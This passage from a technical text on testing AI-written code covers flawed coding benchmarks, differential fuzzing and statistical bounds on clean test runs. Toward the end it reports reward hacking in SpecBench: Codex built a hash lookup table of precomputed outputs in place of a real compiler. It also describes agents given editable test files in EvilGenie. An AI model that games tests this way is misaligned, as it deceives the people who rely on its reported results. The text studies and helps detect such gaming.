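In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used the developers' patch as the reference, but they examined patches by dozens of agents. Their tool prompts a language model with the issue and the existing tests to find where new tests belong and write them. Two researchers reviewed each case where an AI patch and the developers' patch gave different results on a new test.

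In one task, a function in the charting library seaborn had to fit a curve to data with missing values. The developers' patch dropped every row missing either *x* or *y*, while an agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately. In the original test, every row missing one value was also missing the other, so the columns stayed equal in length and both patches passed. The new test had seven rows, one missing only its *x*. The agent's version was left with six *x* values and seven *y* values, and raised an error.

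Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks whose original tests were too weak. Of these, 23 were in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, and 26 were in SWE-bench Verified, with 13 in both. They also found faults in the program that reads the test logs. It had taken the sentence "Tests altering of the primary key" for the name of a test, for example. Correcting it exposed more wrong patches:

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
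|---|---|---|
| Accepted patches for tasks with weak tests | 599 | 584 |
| Rejected by the new tests | 170 (28.4%) | 92 (15.7%) |
| Rejected after the log reader was corrected, all tasks | 64 | 79 |
| Rejected in total, without double counting | 176 | 169 |

The two totals add up to 345 wrongly accepted patches. This figure appears in the abstract alongside the 36 tasks, but the new tests for those tasks caught 262 of the patches, and the corrected log reader revealed the other 83.

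The 169 rejected patches in SWE-bench Verified came from 45 agents, an average of fewer than four each. Rejecting them lowers the average score by less than one percentage point, whereas Wang and colleagues estimated a drop of 6.4 points. The two studies covered different agents and used different methods. Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, wrote new ones for each patch, and extrapolated from a sample. In UTBoost, Yu and colleagues counted only patches that failed a specific test, so their figure is better read as a minimum.

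Small corrections can change a ranking when scores are close. The top two agents on SWE-bench Verified scored 55.0% and 54.2% before the corrections, and both scored 53.6% afterward. The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on Verified and 18 of the 44 on SWE-bench Lite.

### Correct patches that fail the developers' tests

Strict comparison with the developers' patch can also reject correct work. Suppose a user opens an issue requesting a way to remove duplicate rows from a table, but doesn't specify a function name. The developers add a function called `drop_duplicates` and write a test that calls it. An agent writes an equally good function called `remove_duplicates`, but its patch fails the test because it doesn't define `drop_duplicates`.

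OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flaws in their tests or descriptions that could cause correct patches to fail. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue didn't specify, such as a function's name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't mention.

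The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models had trouble with, and flawed tests are one reason for such trouble. It corresponds to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, which is still enough to matter when the best models solve most of the others. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of the flawed tests and because the tasks had leaked into training data. It recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead.

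OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes these tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. In a separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a commenter put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24% and found tests that required the exact class names in the developers' code. The estimates needn't conflict, since a task can be flawed but still solvable.

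The same benchmarks therefore accept some incorrect patches, which raises scores, and reject some correct ones, which lowers them. We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out for any particular model. Tests that depend on unstated details also favour a model trained on the developers' fix, because it may reproduce the name the tests expect.

A tester checking a single patch can avoid much of this by testing through commands or functions that existed before the issue, or that the issue names. If the AI patch and the developers' patch still behave differently, she should judge both against the issue, as with any other difference between a candidate and a reference.

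### Security patches that only stop the crash

Benchmarks often check patches for security bugs in a simpler way, by running the patched program on an input that crashed the original to see whether it still crashes. The person who reports the bug usually supplies this input. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in the SEC-bench benchmark by this measure. It also warns that a patch can suppress the crash without repairing the fault, or can break normal uses of the program.

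Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how often a patch that stops the crash fails a stricter check. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, they took the tests that the maintainers had added along with their own fix. They then compared three Claude models:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the project's older tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests |
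|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 101 of the 112 cases, but 33 of those 101 patches failed the maintainers' new tests. The older tests did little to separate good patches from bad ones because they mainly check that nothing else has broken. A patch that changes nothing would normally pass them.

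A bug in the programming language PHP shows what the new tests add. The function `range` builds a list of values between two endpoints. For some mixtures of types, it wrongly treated both endpoints as text, and the call `range(9.9, [])` crashed. One possible patch raises an error unless both endpoints are text. It stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept by converting `'0'` to a number. The maintainers' patch keeps this conversion, and their new test checks for it. In the notation used above, `range(9.9, [])` is in *A* and `range(9.9, '0')` is outside it.

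Failing a maintainers' test is strong but not conclusive evidence against a patch. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tests may be incomplete or too narrow, a problem OpenAI also found in SWE-bench. Some of the 33 patches could therefore be acceptable.

The test set-up can also reject a correct patch. In Fiber, a web framework, an agent repaired the fault and sensibly extended an existing test. When the benchmark tried to add the maintainers' version to the same test file, the two sets of edits clashed and the benchmark recorded a failure. Such clashes could affect up to about 32% of the cases in a complete run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

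An agent's success also depends on what it knows about the project. When Claude Sonnet 4.0 received instructions for building and testing the C and C++ projects, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%. The share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or from 7 to 9 of the 25 cases. These are single runs, so the increase in passing patches could be chance. The increase in stopped crashes shows that two studies can report very different success rates for the same model on the same bugs, depending on the instructions they give it.

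### Checking a translation by differential fuzzing

A translation from one programming language to another is simpler to specify than a patch. No behaviour should change, so *A* is empty and the original program can be the reference for every valid input. The tester can use a fuzzer to search for inputs on which the two versions differ:

1. Write a small wrapper around each version that reads inputs and writes results in a shared format, such as JSON.
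2. Let the fuzzer generate inputs, guided by its coverage of both programs.
3. Run both versions on each input, and compare the results, errors and any files they write.
4. Shorten the inputs that expose a difference, and give them to the model with a request to repair the translation.
5. Repeat the test with new inputs, because the model may have repaired only the cases it saw.

The languages themselves cause many of the differences. Suppose the original is this C function, which returns the average of two whole numbers without the fraction:

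```c
int average(int a, int b) { return (a + b) / 2; }
```

A model might translate it into Python like this:

```python
def average(a, b):
    return (a + b) // 2
```

The two functions look equivalent but differ only when the sum is negative and odd, because C drops the fraction while Python's `//` rounds down. For −3 and 0, the C function returns −1 and the Python function returns −2. If the fuzzer draws small positive and negative numbers at random, about a quarter of the pairs will expose the fault, but a test set with only positive numbers will never expose it.

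Some disagreements occur even when the translation is correct. On most computers, a C `int` can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647. If both inputs are 2,000,000,000, their sum is too large and the C standard doesn't define the result, while the Python version returns 2,000,000,000. The tester can exclude such inputs in the contract, but if other software depends on what the compiled C program returns, she may need to preserve that result.

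The wrapper can create false differences or hide real ones. For example, C normally measures string length in bytes and Python in characters, so "café" usually has length 5 in C and 4 in Python. Whether this matters depends on what the program does with the length. A wrapper that accepted only plain English text would hide the difference.

For a large program, the tester should compare individual functions as well as the whole. A mismatch in one function is easier to trace, but only a test of the whole program can show that the translated functions work together.

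### A C compiler written by Claude

When an agent writes a new program from scratch, there is no original to compare it with, but an established program may do the same job. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 Claude agents write a C compiler in Rust. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor.

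Two correct compilers can translate the same program into different machine code, so the tester has to run the compiled programs and compare what they do, rather than compare the output files. The agents could do this easily with small test programs, but the Linux kernel is one huge program. When it failed, every agent ran into the same fault, tried to fix it, and overwrote the other agents' work.

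Carlini solved this by using GCC, the standard open-source C compiler, as the reference. A script randomly chose most of the kernel's files to compile with GCC and compiled the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow the search. Different agents could then work on faults in different files. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

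Carlini warns that the agents will solve the wrong problem if the check isn't nearly perfect. This check didn't cover invalid code, because every file in the Linux kernel is valid code that GCC accepts. A compiler must also detect mistakes and report them to the programmer, and successful kernel builds can't show whether it does.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, a benchmark that compares agents' scores on visible and held-out tests, found that Claude's compiler often fails to do so. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests, which means that it failed about 50 of the latter. Nearly all the difference came from 61 tests that contain invalid C. Claude's compiler accepted programs like these without complaint, although GCC rejects them:

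- A function with two parameters receives three arguments.
- The same variable is declared twice in one block.
- A `break` statement appears outside any loop.
- A variable for a fractional number starts with the text `"hello"`.

The compiler passed more than 97% of the held-out tests that combine several language features in a valid program. If it did as well on all 238 valid held-out programs, it must have failed at least 43 of the 61 invalid ones.

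The labels "visible" and "held-out" fit this compiler poorly. Zhao and colleagues state that its makers never used SpecBench and worked entirely with the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 difficult C programs. The 46 visible tests therefore played no part in its development, but 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the torture suite, so they weren't held out for this compiler. This overlap makes the good results on valid programs weaker evidence than they appear, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from the failures on invalid programs.

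Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a case of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. They conclude that it can occur even under continuous human supervision. Carlini, who ran the project, says the agents worked without active human intervention, so the case is poor evidence about supervised work. Zhao and colleagues also give a simpler explanation, which is that the tests used in development contained no invalid programs.

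The tester can find this kind of fault by differential testing if she widens the input contract from correct C programs to any text that a programmer might give the compiler. She can introduce one mistake into a working program, such as a deleted declaration or an extra argument, and check whether both compilers reject it. GCC accepts some code that the C standard doesn't allow, so when only Claude's compiler rejects a program, she has to consult the standard before recording a fault.

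## Calculating how much a run without failures proves

Many differential tests end without a disagreement. A tester who has run a thousand or a million inputs will then want to know how often to expect the candidate to fail. Elementary probability gives a simple answer, but only under conditions that generated inputs seldom meet.

### The 3/*n* bound

Suppose the candidate gives a wrong output on a share *p* of the inputs it will receive in real use. It may respond to a given input the same way every time. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software is either correct or incorrect, and that its failures look random because its inputs arrive at random.

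If the tester draws *n* inputs independently from real use, the candidate passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, but only about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000. To turn this into a limit on *p*, the tester finds the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

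The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on at most 0.3% of inputs. After 1,000,000, the limit falls to 0.0003%, but no number of clean tests brings it to zero.

Medical statisticians use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 operations without complications.

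"95% confidence" means that if *p* were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such runs would be clean. It doesn't mean that *p* has a 95% chance of being below the limit, which also depends on what the tester believed before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that starting assumptions meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. If the tester starts by treating every value of *p* as equally likely, the expected value of *p* after 1,000 clean tests is about one in 1,000. If she starts with the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, it is about one in 2,000. The paper recommends using what is already known, such as how often the same model's programs have been wrong.

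A limit on the failure rate that sounds low may be far too high for a program that runs constantly. Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control system that reads ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. A million clean tests would be consistent with a program that fails on two flights out of three. To meet a target of one failure in a billion flights, the program can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. At ten inputs a second, a program that just met the target would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure.

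If a test fails and the tester repairs the program, she has to start counting passes again, because the earlier ones came from a different program. Some statistical models are meant to avoid this by extrapolating from a series of repairs. Butler and Finelli fitted one to an experiment in which the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The model predicted that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the same target, and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

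### When the assumptions fail

Mutated inputs are not independent. EvalPlus starts from about 30 seeds per task and aims for 1,000 further inputs. If all the variants of a seed exercised the program in the same way, the tester would in effect have only 30 tests, and the limit on *p* would be 9.5% instead of 0.3%. The correct limit lies somewhere between these two figures, and the tester usually can't tell where.

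Generated inputs also don't come from real use. The faulty function for task 58 would almost certainly pass 1,000 tests on random lists that rarely share an element. The 3/*n* bound would be correct for such lists, but users who want the common elements of two lists probably have lists that overlap.

The tester can allow for this if she knows roughly how the test inputs differ from those in real use. If no input is more than *w* times as likely in real use as in the tests, the failure rate in real use is at most *w* times the rate in the tests, so the limit for real use is 3*w*/*n*. With *w* = 10, a million tests without a failure give a limit of 0.003%.

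A fault that depends on one particular value can make *w* enormous. In Java, the standard function for absolute values returns a negative result for exactly one 32-bit whole number, −2,147,483,648, because the positive version doesn't fit in 32 bits. Suppose a candidate mishandles this value. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such numbers, so the chance that a million uniformly random inputs include it is

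$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{32}}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.02\%$$

If real inputs were also uniformly random, the fault would hardly matter. But some software uses this number to mark a missing value, so it might appear in a tenth of all records. Then *w* is about 430 million, and the limit is useless. The tester would need about 13 billion random inputs for a 95% chance of hitting the value. Trying all 4.3 billion possible values would be faster, taking 72 minutes at a million a second. A tester who always includes the smallest and largest allowed values would find the fault immediately.

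The bound also doesn't account for the cost of each failure, and a rare failure may be the most expensive. Suppose a payment program passes a million tests, and its worst possible error would cost $50 million. If failures occurred at the upper bound of three in a million and each cost that much, the expected loss would be $150 per payment. That figure is close to a worst case, and Winkler and colleagues caution that using such bounds in later decisions to be conservative may backfire. The tester can instead test large payments separately and calculate their own bound. If only 50 of the million tests involved large payments, the bound on their failure rate is about 6%.

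A run without failures bounds only the rate of failures that the oracle can detect. In a differential test, *p* is the rate of disagreement with the reference, so it doesn't count mistakes that both programs share. In a metamorphic test, *p* is the rate at which the program breaks the relation, so the shortest-path program that always returns 0 would pass every test of renaming, scaling and adding a road.

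### Estimating what a fuzzer has yet to find

A fuzzer can run for days without a crash while still reaching new parts of the program. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, adapted a method from ecology to estimate how much remains undiscovered. If an ecologist has caught many insects of species that appear only once in her sample, the next insect has a good chance of belonging to a new species. In testing, each input corresponds to an insect. Its species is the path it takes through the code, together with whether it crashes the program. The Good-Turing estimate is

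$$\text{chance that the next input shows something new} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where *f*₁ is the number of species that exactly one input has shown. Böhme ran AFL, a coverage-guided fuzzer, on the image library libjpeg-turbo and found no crashes:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance of a new path on the next input | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
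| Inputs expected before the next new path | 142,000 | 1.3 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The estimate shows that discoveries had become about nine times rarer, although a tester who looked only at the last row would conclude that they were speeding up. Böhme suggests stopping at this point. Six more days raised the estimated share of reachable paths covered only from about 98% to 99.7%.

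The first crash would also be a new species, so the chance of a crash can't exceed the chance of finding a new species. But most new paths are harmless, so this limit is very loose. If the inputs had been independent, the 3/*n* rule would have limited the chance of a crash to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ after twelve hours, 150 times lower than the Good-Turing figure. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to keep fuzzing.

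The estimate can also be far too low. Every input takes the same path through the function for task 58, so if the first two outputs are correct, no species has been seen exactly once and the estimate is zero, even though the function is wrong. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, avoid a zero by setting the number of such species to at least 1, which would give 1/*n* here.

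A coverage-guided fuzzer changes its behaviour whenever it saves an input that reaches new code, so the chance of triggering a given fault can rise during the run. Böhme reported in 2018 that the estimates worked well despite this. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially understate the risk in guided fuzzing. An engineer who relied on them might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk down to the estimate.

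Lee and Böhme tested newer estimators on eight programs. For unguided fuzzing, they found that the usual version of Good-Turing is often too high, because it counts pieces of code separately even when they always run together. In their illustration, the hundredth input enters a long, rarely used part of a program. The number of code blocks seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated probability becomes 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached such blocks, which gives 3/100. This cut the median error to about a fifth.

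Estimation remained difficult for guided fuzzing. One existing estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs. Lee and Böhme's estimator was typically about 30 times too high, which would lead testers to run longer than they need to. That wastes computer time but is safer than stopping too soon.

All these estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the result as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's. An attacker with a better fuzzer may have a much higher chance of finding one.

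### Selecting a program from many candidates

AI systems make it easy to generate a hundred programs and keep one that passes, but selecting a program this way makes its clean test run weaker evidence. Suppose 100 candidates each fail on 0.3% of inputs, and a tester runs 1,000 tests on each. Each candidate has about a 5% chance of passing every test, so about five will probably pass. If the tester reports only that one of them passed 1,000 tests, readers can't tell that she selected it from 100 candidates.

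To be 95% confident about all *k* candidates at once, she can divide the 5% chance of error among them:

$$(1-p)^n = \frac{0.05}{k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln(k/0.05)}{n}$$

For 100 candidates, the limit is about 7.6/*n*, or 0.76% after 1,000 tests. The limit rises slowly with the number of candidates, so getting back to the original 0.3% takes about 2,500 tests. The tester can also choose one candidate and run it on *n* fresh inputs. If it passes them all, its limit is 3/*n* again. If it fails and she moves on to another candidate, she is selecting again, and the 3/*n* limit no longer holds.

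She may also want to know how likely it is that an accepted program contains any fault. Let *w* now be the share of candidates that are wrong and *m* the miss rate, meaning the share of wrong candidates that pass. If every correct program passes, then

$$\text{share of accepted programs that are wrong} = \frac{wm}{wm+(1-w)}$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates are wrong and the tests miss 20% of them. The tester accepts 700 correct programs and 60 wrong ones, so about 8% of the accepted programs are wrong. The same tests give very different results for better and worse models:

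| Candidates that are wrong | Accepted programs that are wrong, with a 20% miss rate | With a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| 70% | 31.8% | 10.4% |

Averages over many tasks can hide the worst cases. If a task is too hard for the model, every candidate is wrong, and so is any program that passes. With a 20% miss rate and ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one wrong program passes is 89%. The miss rate also rises if the system revises its programs until they pass the same tests.

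### Coverage and mutants as measures of test strength

The tester can't measure the miss rate directly, because she doesn't know which accepted programs are wrong. One substitute is coverage, the share of statements or branches that the tests run. The programmer's three examples for `longest_run` ran every statement and both outcomes of the `if` but still missed the fault.

Another is the mutation score. The tester makes mutants of a program and calculates the share that at least one test detects, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original. A correct `longest_run` ends with `return max(best, current)`. The table shows what three mutants of it return:

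| Version | `"aabc"` | `"xyyyz"` | `"abc"` | `"abbb"` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| `current = 1` becomes `current = 0` | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| `best = max(best, current)` becomes `best = current` | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| `max(best, current)` becomes `best` in the last line | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The three original examples detect two of the three mutants, for a score of 67%. The undetected mutant is the model's faulty function, and a tester trying to detect it would be led to a string such as `"abbb"`. A fourth mutant could start `best` at 1 instead of 0. It differs from the correct version only on the empty string, so if the input contract excludes that string, no valid test can detect it.

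If mutants failed in the same way as real mistakes, a mutation score of 80% would suggest that the tests miss about 20% of real mistakes. In EvalPlus's reduction experiment, tests chosen with mutants caught more wrong programs than tests chosen by branch coverage. A larger study, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026), gives less reason to trust either measure.

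The researchers had five models write 233,300 Python programs for the tasks in four benchmarks, half from the original descriptions and half from deliberately defective ones. They compared the programs with the reference solutions and found 73,785 faulty ones. They discarded the easier faults, which at least a quarter of the tests exposed, and kept only the hardest fault for each model and task, 6,066 in all.

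Language models then wrote a pool of tests. For each fault, the researchers drew tests from the pool at random and kept each one that increased statement coverage, until the selected tests covered as much as the whole pool. They did this 100 times and repeated the procedure for branch coverage and mutation score. A test triggered a fault if the faulty program and the reference gave different outputs. It detected the fault only if the expected output written in the test also showed that the program was wrong.

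On average, the tests triggered 32.9% of the faults when selected by statement coverage, 38.9% by branch coverage and 32.2% by mutation score. They detected only 1 to 2% of the faults, because the models usually wrote expected outputs that failed to expose them. Konstantinou and colleagues also found this weakness when models saw faulty code before writing tests. If a correct reference supplied the expected outputs, every triggered fault would count as detected, so the trigger rates are the relevant figures for differential testing.

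Averaging the results of the five models on each benchmark gives these shares of faults triggered:

| Benchmark | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| MBPP | 34% | 50% | 27% |
| BigCodeBench | 40% | 44% | 47% |
| NaturalCodeBench | 42% | 44% | 39% |

In Hamidi and colleagues' results, no measure was best everywhere, and all three improved little on random selection for a given number of tests. On MBPP, branch coverage triggered almost twice as many faults as mutation score, although the paper describes the differences between the three measures as small. Mutation testing had the lowest overall average, although the paper states that it marginally outperforms coverage at triggering faults.

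The researchers then tried to correct the expected outputs. They gave a model the task description and the inputs that triggered faults, but not the faulty code, and asked it to work out the right results. For the tests selected by mutation score, the average share of faults detected rose from about 2% to 8.5%. The highest share for any combination was 28.6%, for GPT-5-mini's faults on BigCodeBench.

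Detection didn't change for the tests selected by coverage. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only the expected outputs changed, not the inputs. But the tests selected by mutation score also kept the same inputs and changed only in their expected outputs, so the lack of improvement remains unexplained.

These percentages don't apply to AI-written faults in general, because the researchers deliberately removed the easy ones, which made up more than half of the total. Some of the remaining "faults" may also be reasonable interpretations of a defective description. The study still shows that a test set can match a much larger pool on coverage or mutation score and miss most of the difficult faults. A low mutation score shows a tester where her tests are weak, but she can't calculate the percentage of faults they miss by subtracting a high score from 100%.

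### What a test report should state

*Assurances in Software Testing* recommends that a security certificate state the conditions under which its statistical guarantees hold. A report on AI-written code needs the same information, because "passed 210,000 tests" can describe strong evidence or almost none. An invented report on a repaired `longest_run`, with the slow brute-force version as the reference, might read as follows:

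| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the inputs | Strings drawn at random from last month's requests, and mutations of 30 hand-written strings |
| Number of inputs | 10,000 from requests and 200,000 mutations, with no disagreements |
| Input contract | Text of 1 to 100 characters |
| Comparison rule | Same whole number; any error or a run longer than one second counts as a failure |
| Mutants detected | 48 of 50; the other two differ only on the empty string, which the contract excludes |
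| Candidates tried | 20, all on the same inputs |

A reader can use these entries to calculate the limit, which is about 6/*n* for 20 candidates. Only the 10,000 strings from real requests count towards *n*, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the program disagrees with the reference on at most 0.06% of requests like last month's. The 200,000 mutations may well have exposed faults in other candidates, but they don't lower this figure. A reader would calculate 0.03% if the report left out the number of candidates, and about 0.0014% if it also left out the source of the inputs.

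## Detecting programs that memorise the tests

The calculations in the previous section assume that nobody fitted the program to the test inputs. But an AI agent often sees some of the tests and keeps revising its program until they pass. The resulting program may pass those tests but fail on most other inputs.

### Stored answers, narrow fits and recalled solutions

Here are two more functions that pass the programmer's three examples for `longest_run`:

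```python
def stored(s):
    return {"aabc": 2, "xyyyz": 3, "abc": 1}.get(s, 0)

def fitted(s):
    return len(s) - len(set(s)) + 1
```

The function `stored` looks up the string in a table of answers and returns 0 for any string that isn't there. The function `fitted` subtracts the number of different characters from the string's length and adds 1. The result is correct only if at most one character repeats and all its copies are side by side, which is true of all three examples.

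A model may also have seen a correct `longest_run` during training and simply reproduce it:

| Input | Correct answer | `stored` | `fitted` | Recalled correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"aabc"` | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `"xyyyz"` | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `"abc"` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `"qqrs"` | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| `"abab"` | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Fresh inputs expose `stored` almost immediately. They usually expose `fitted` too, since it typically returns about 7 for a random string of twenty letters when the right answer is 1 or 2. No input can expose the recalled solution, because it is correct. A researcher needs tasks whose solutions the model can't have seen to find out whether it can program.

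### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure how much good results on visible tests overstate a program's quality. It has 30 systems-programming tasks in C, Python and Go, ranging in size from a JSON parser, whose reference program has about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, whose reference program has about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run after every revision. An average of 93 more tests per task stay hidden.

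Each visible test checks a single feature. For a database that answers queries in the SQL language, one test joins two tables, another groups rows, and another filters the groups. A held-out test may do all of this in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and the reference program passes both sets of tests. If $s_{\text{visible}}$ and $s_{\text{held-out}}$ are the shares of tests that the agent's program passes, the gap is

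$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

Agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Programs by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored on average about 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. This gap tended to be larger for models with lower scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, although their visible scores were almost the same as those of stronger models. Even the strongest models had some gap.

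Larger programs also had larger gaps. The paper's abstract reports that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The detailed analysis gives about 27 points for the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. At this rate, the 90th percentile would rise by about 50 points between the smallest task and the largest. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

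Zhao and colleagues attribute this growth to the number of ways features can interact. Ten features need only ten single-feature tests, but they form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. But program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in results, because some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

An obvious remedy is to show the agent some tests that combine features. This reduced the gap on the SQL task from 35 points to 9, but the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. The additional tests seem to help an agent that could handle the combinations but had no reason to try.

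### A lookup table in place of a compiler

The compiler task also produced the clearest case of stored answers. OpenAI's Codex was working under AIDE, a search program that keeps many versions of the code and develops the ones that score best on the visible tests. Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC, which was installed on the machine, ran them, and wrote their outputs into a 2,900-line table.

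The resulting "compiler" calculates a hash of the C code, a short number that serves as a fingerprint of the text, and looks it up in the table. It then produces a program that prints the stored output, without ever analysing the code. Changing a single character of the source changes the hash, so the lookup fails.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines:

| Version | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
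|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

AIDE selected the lookup table because it compared only the visible scores. Testing both candidates on a few new C programs would probably have reversed the choice. With three programs as hard as the held-out tests, the real compiler would have about an 81% chance of handling at least one, while the table would almost certainly fail on all three.

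### What the gap counts

Zhao and colleagues call this measure the reward hacking gap. A program can have a positive gap because its author tried but failed to make it general, although Zhao and colleagues argue that any positive gap reflects gaming. Suppose each feature of a database works in 90% of situations, and failures are independent. Tests of one feature will pass 90% of the time, but queries that use three features will pass only about 73% of the time, which gives a gap of 17 points without any gaming.

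Zhao and colleagues' own case studies support this objection. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the agent had written a separate piece of code for each feature. For example, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join. They do not consider this deliberate. In the range of programs they classified, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and most failures came from features that didn't work together or from missed edge cases. The gap for Claude's C compiler came mostly from invalid programs, which its developers' tests had never included.

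The gap therefore measures how much the visible score overstates the program's quality, not how often agents cheat. The distinction hardly matters to a tester deciding whether to accept the program, because both kinds of failure make it wrong. The tester also needs the held-out score, since a program that doesn't work at all can have a gap of zero, as some compilers in the study did.

Small test sets add some uncertainty. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one accounts for about nine points.

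### When a constant answer is usually right

A program that knows nothing about the task can still pass many fresh tests if there are few possible outputs. Suppose a function must report whether a whole number between 1 and 65,536 is prime. About 10% of these numbers are prime, so a function that always returns `False` is right about 90% of the time. The chance that it passes 50 tests on random inputs is

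$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

The chance is much higher when the common answer is even more common:

| Fresh inputs | Constant is right 90% of the time | Constant is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 500 | Practically zero | 0.7% |

The tester can avoid most of this risk by choosing inputs according to their correct answers, which the reference program can supply. If half of the 50 inputs are prime, a function that always returns `False` or always returns `True` is certain to fail.

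A more elaborate shortcut can also pass this check. For example, a function might handle 2, 3, 5 and 7 correctly, then test other numbers only for divisibility by those four primes. It would be right on every prime above 7 and on most other numbers, but wrong on 121, which is 11 × 11. To catch such errors, the tester would also need composite numbers whose prime factors are all larger than 7.

### Held-out tests and model judges

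Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found such shortcuts in AI-written programs. They gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and put most of the tests in a file that the agents could read and edit. They withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also had other language models read each problem and the finished program and judge whether the program was a legitimate attempt.

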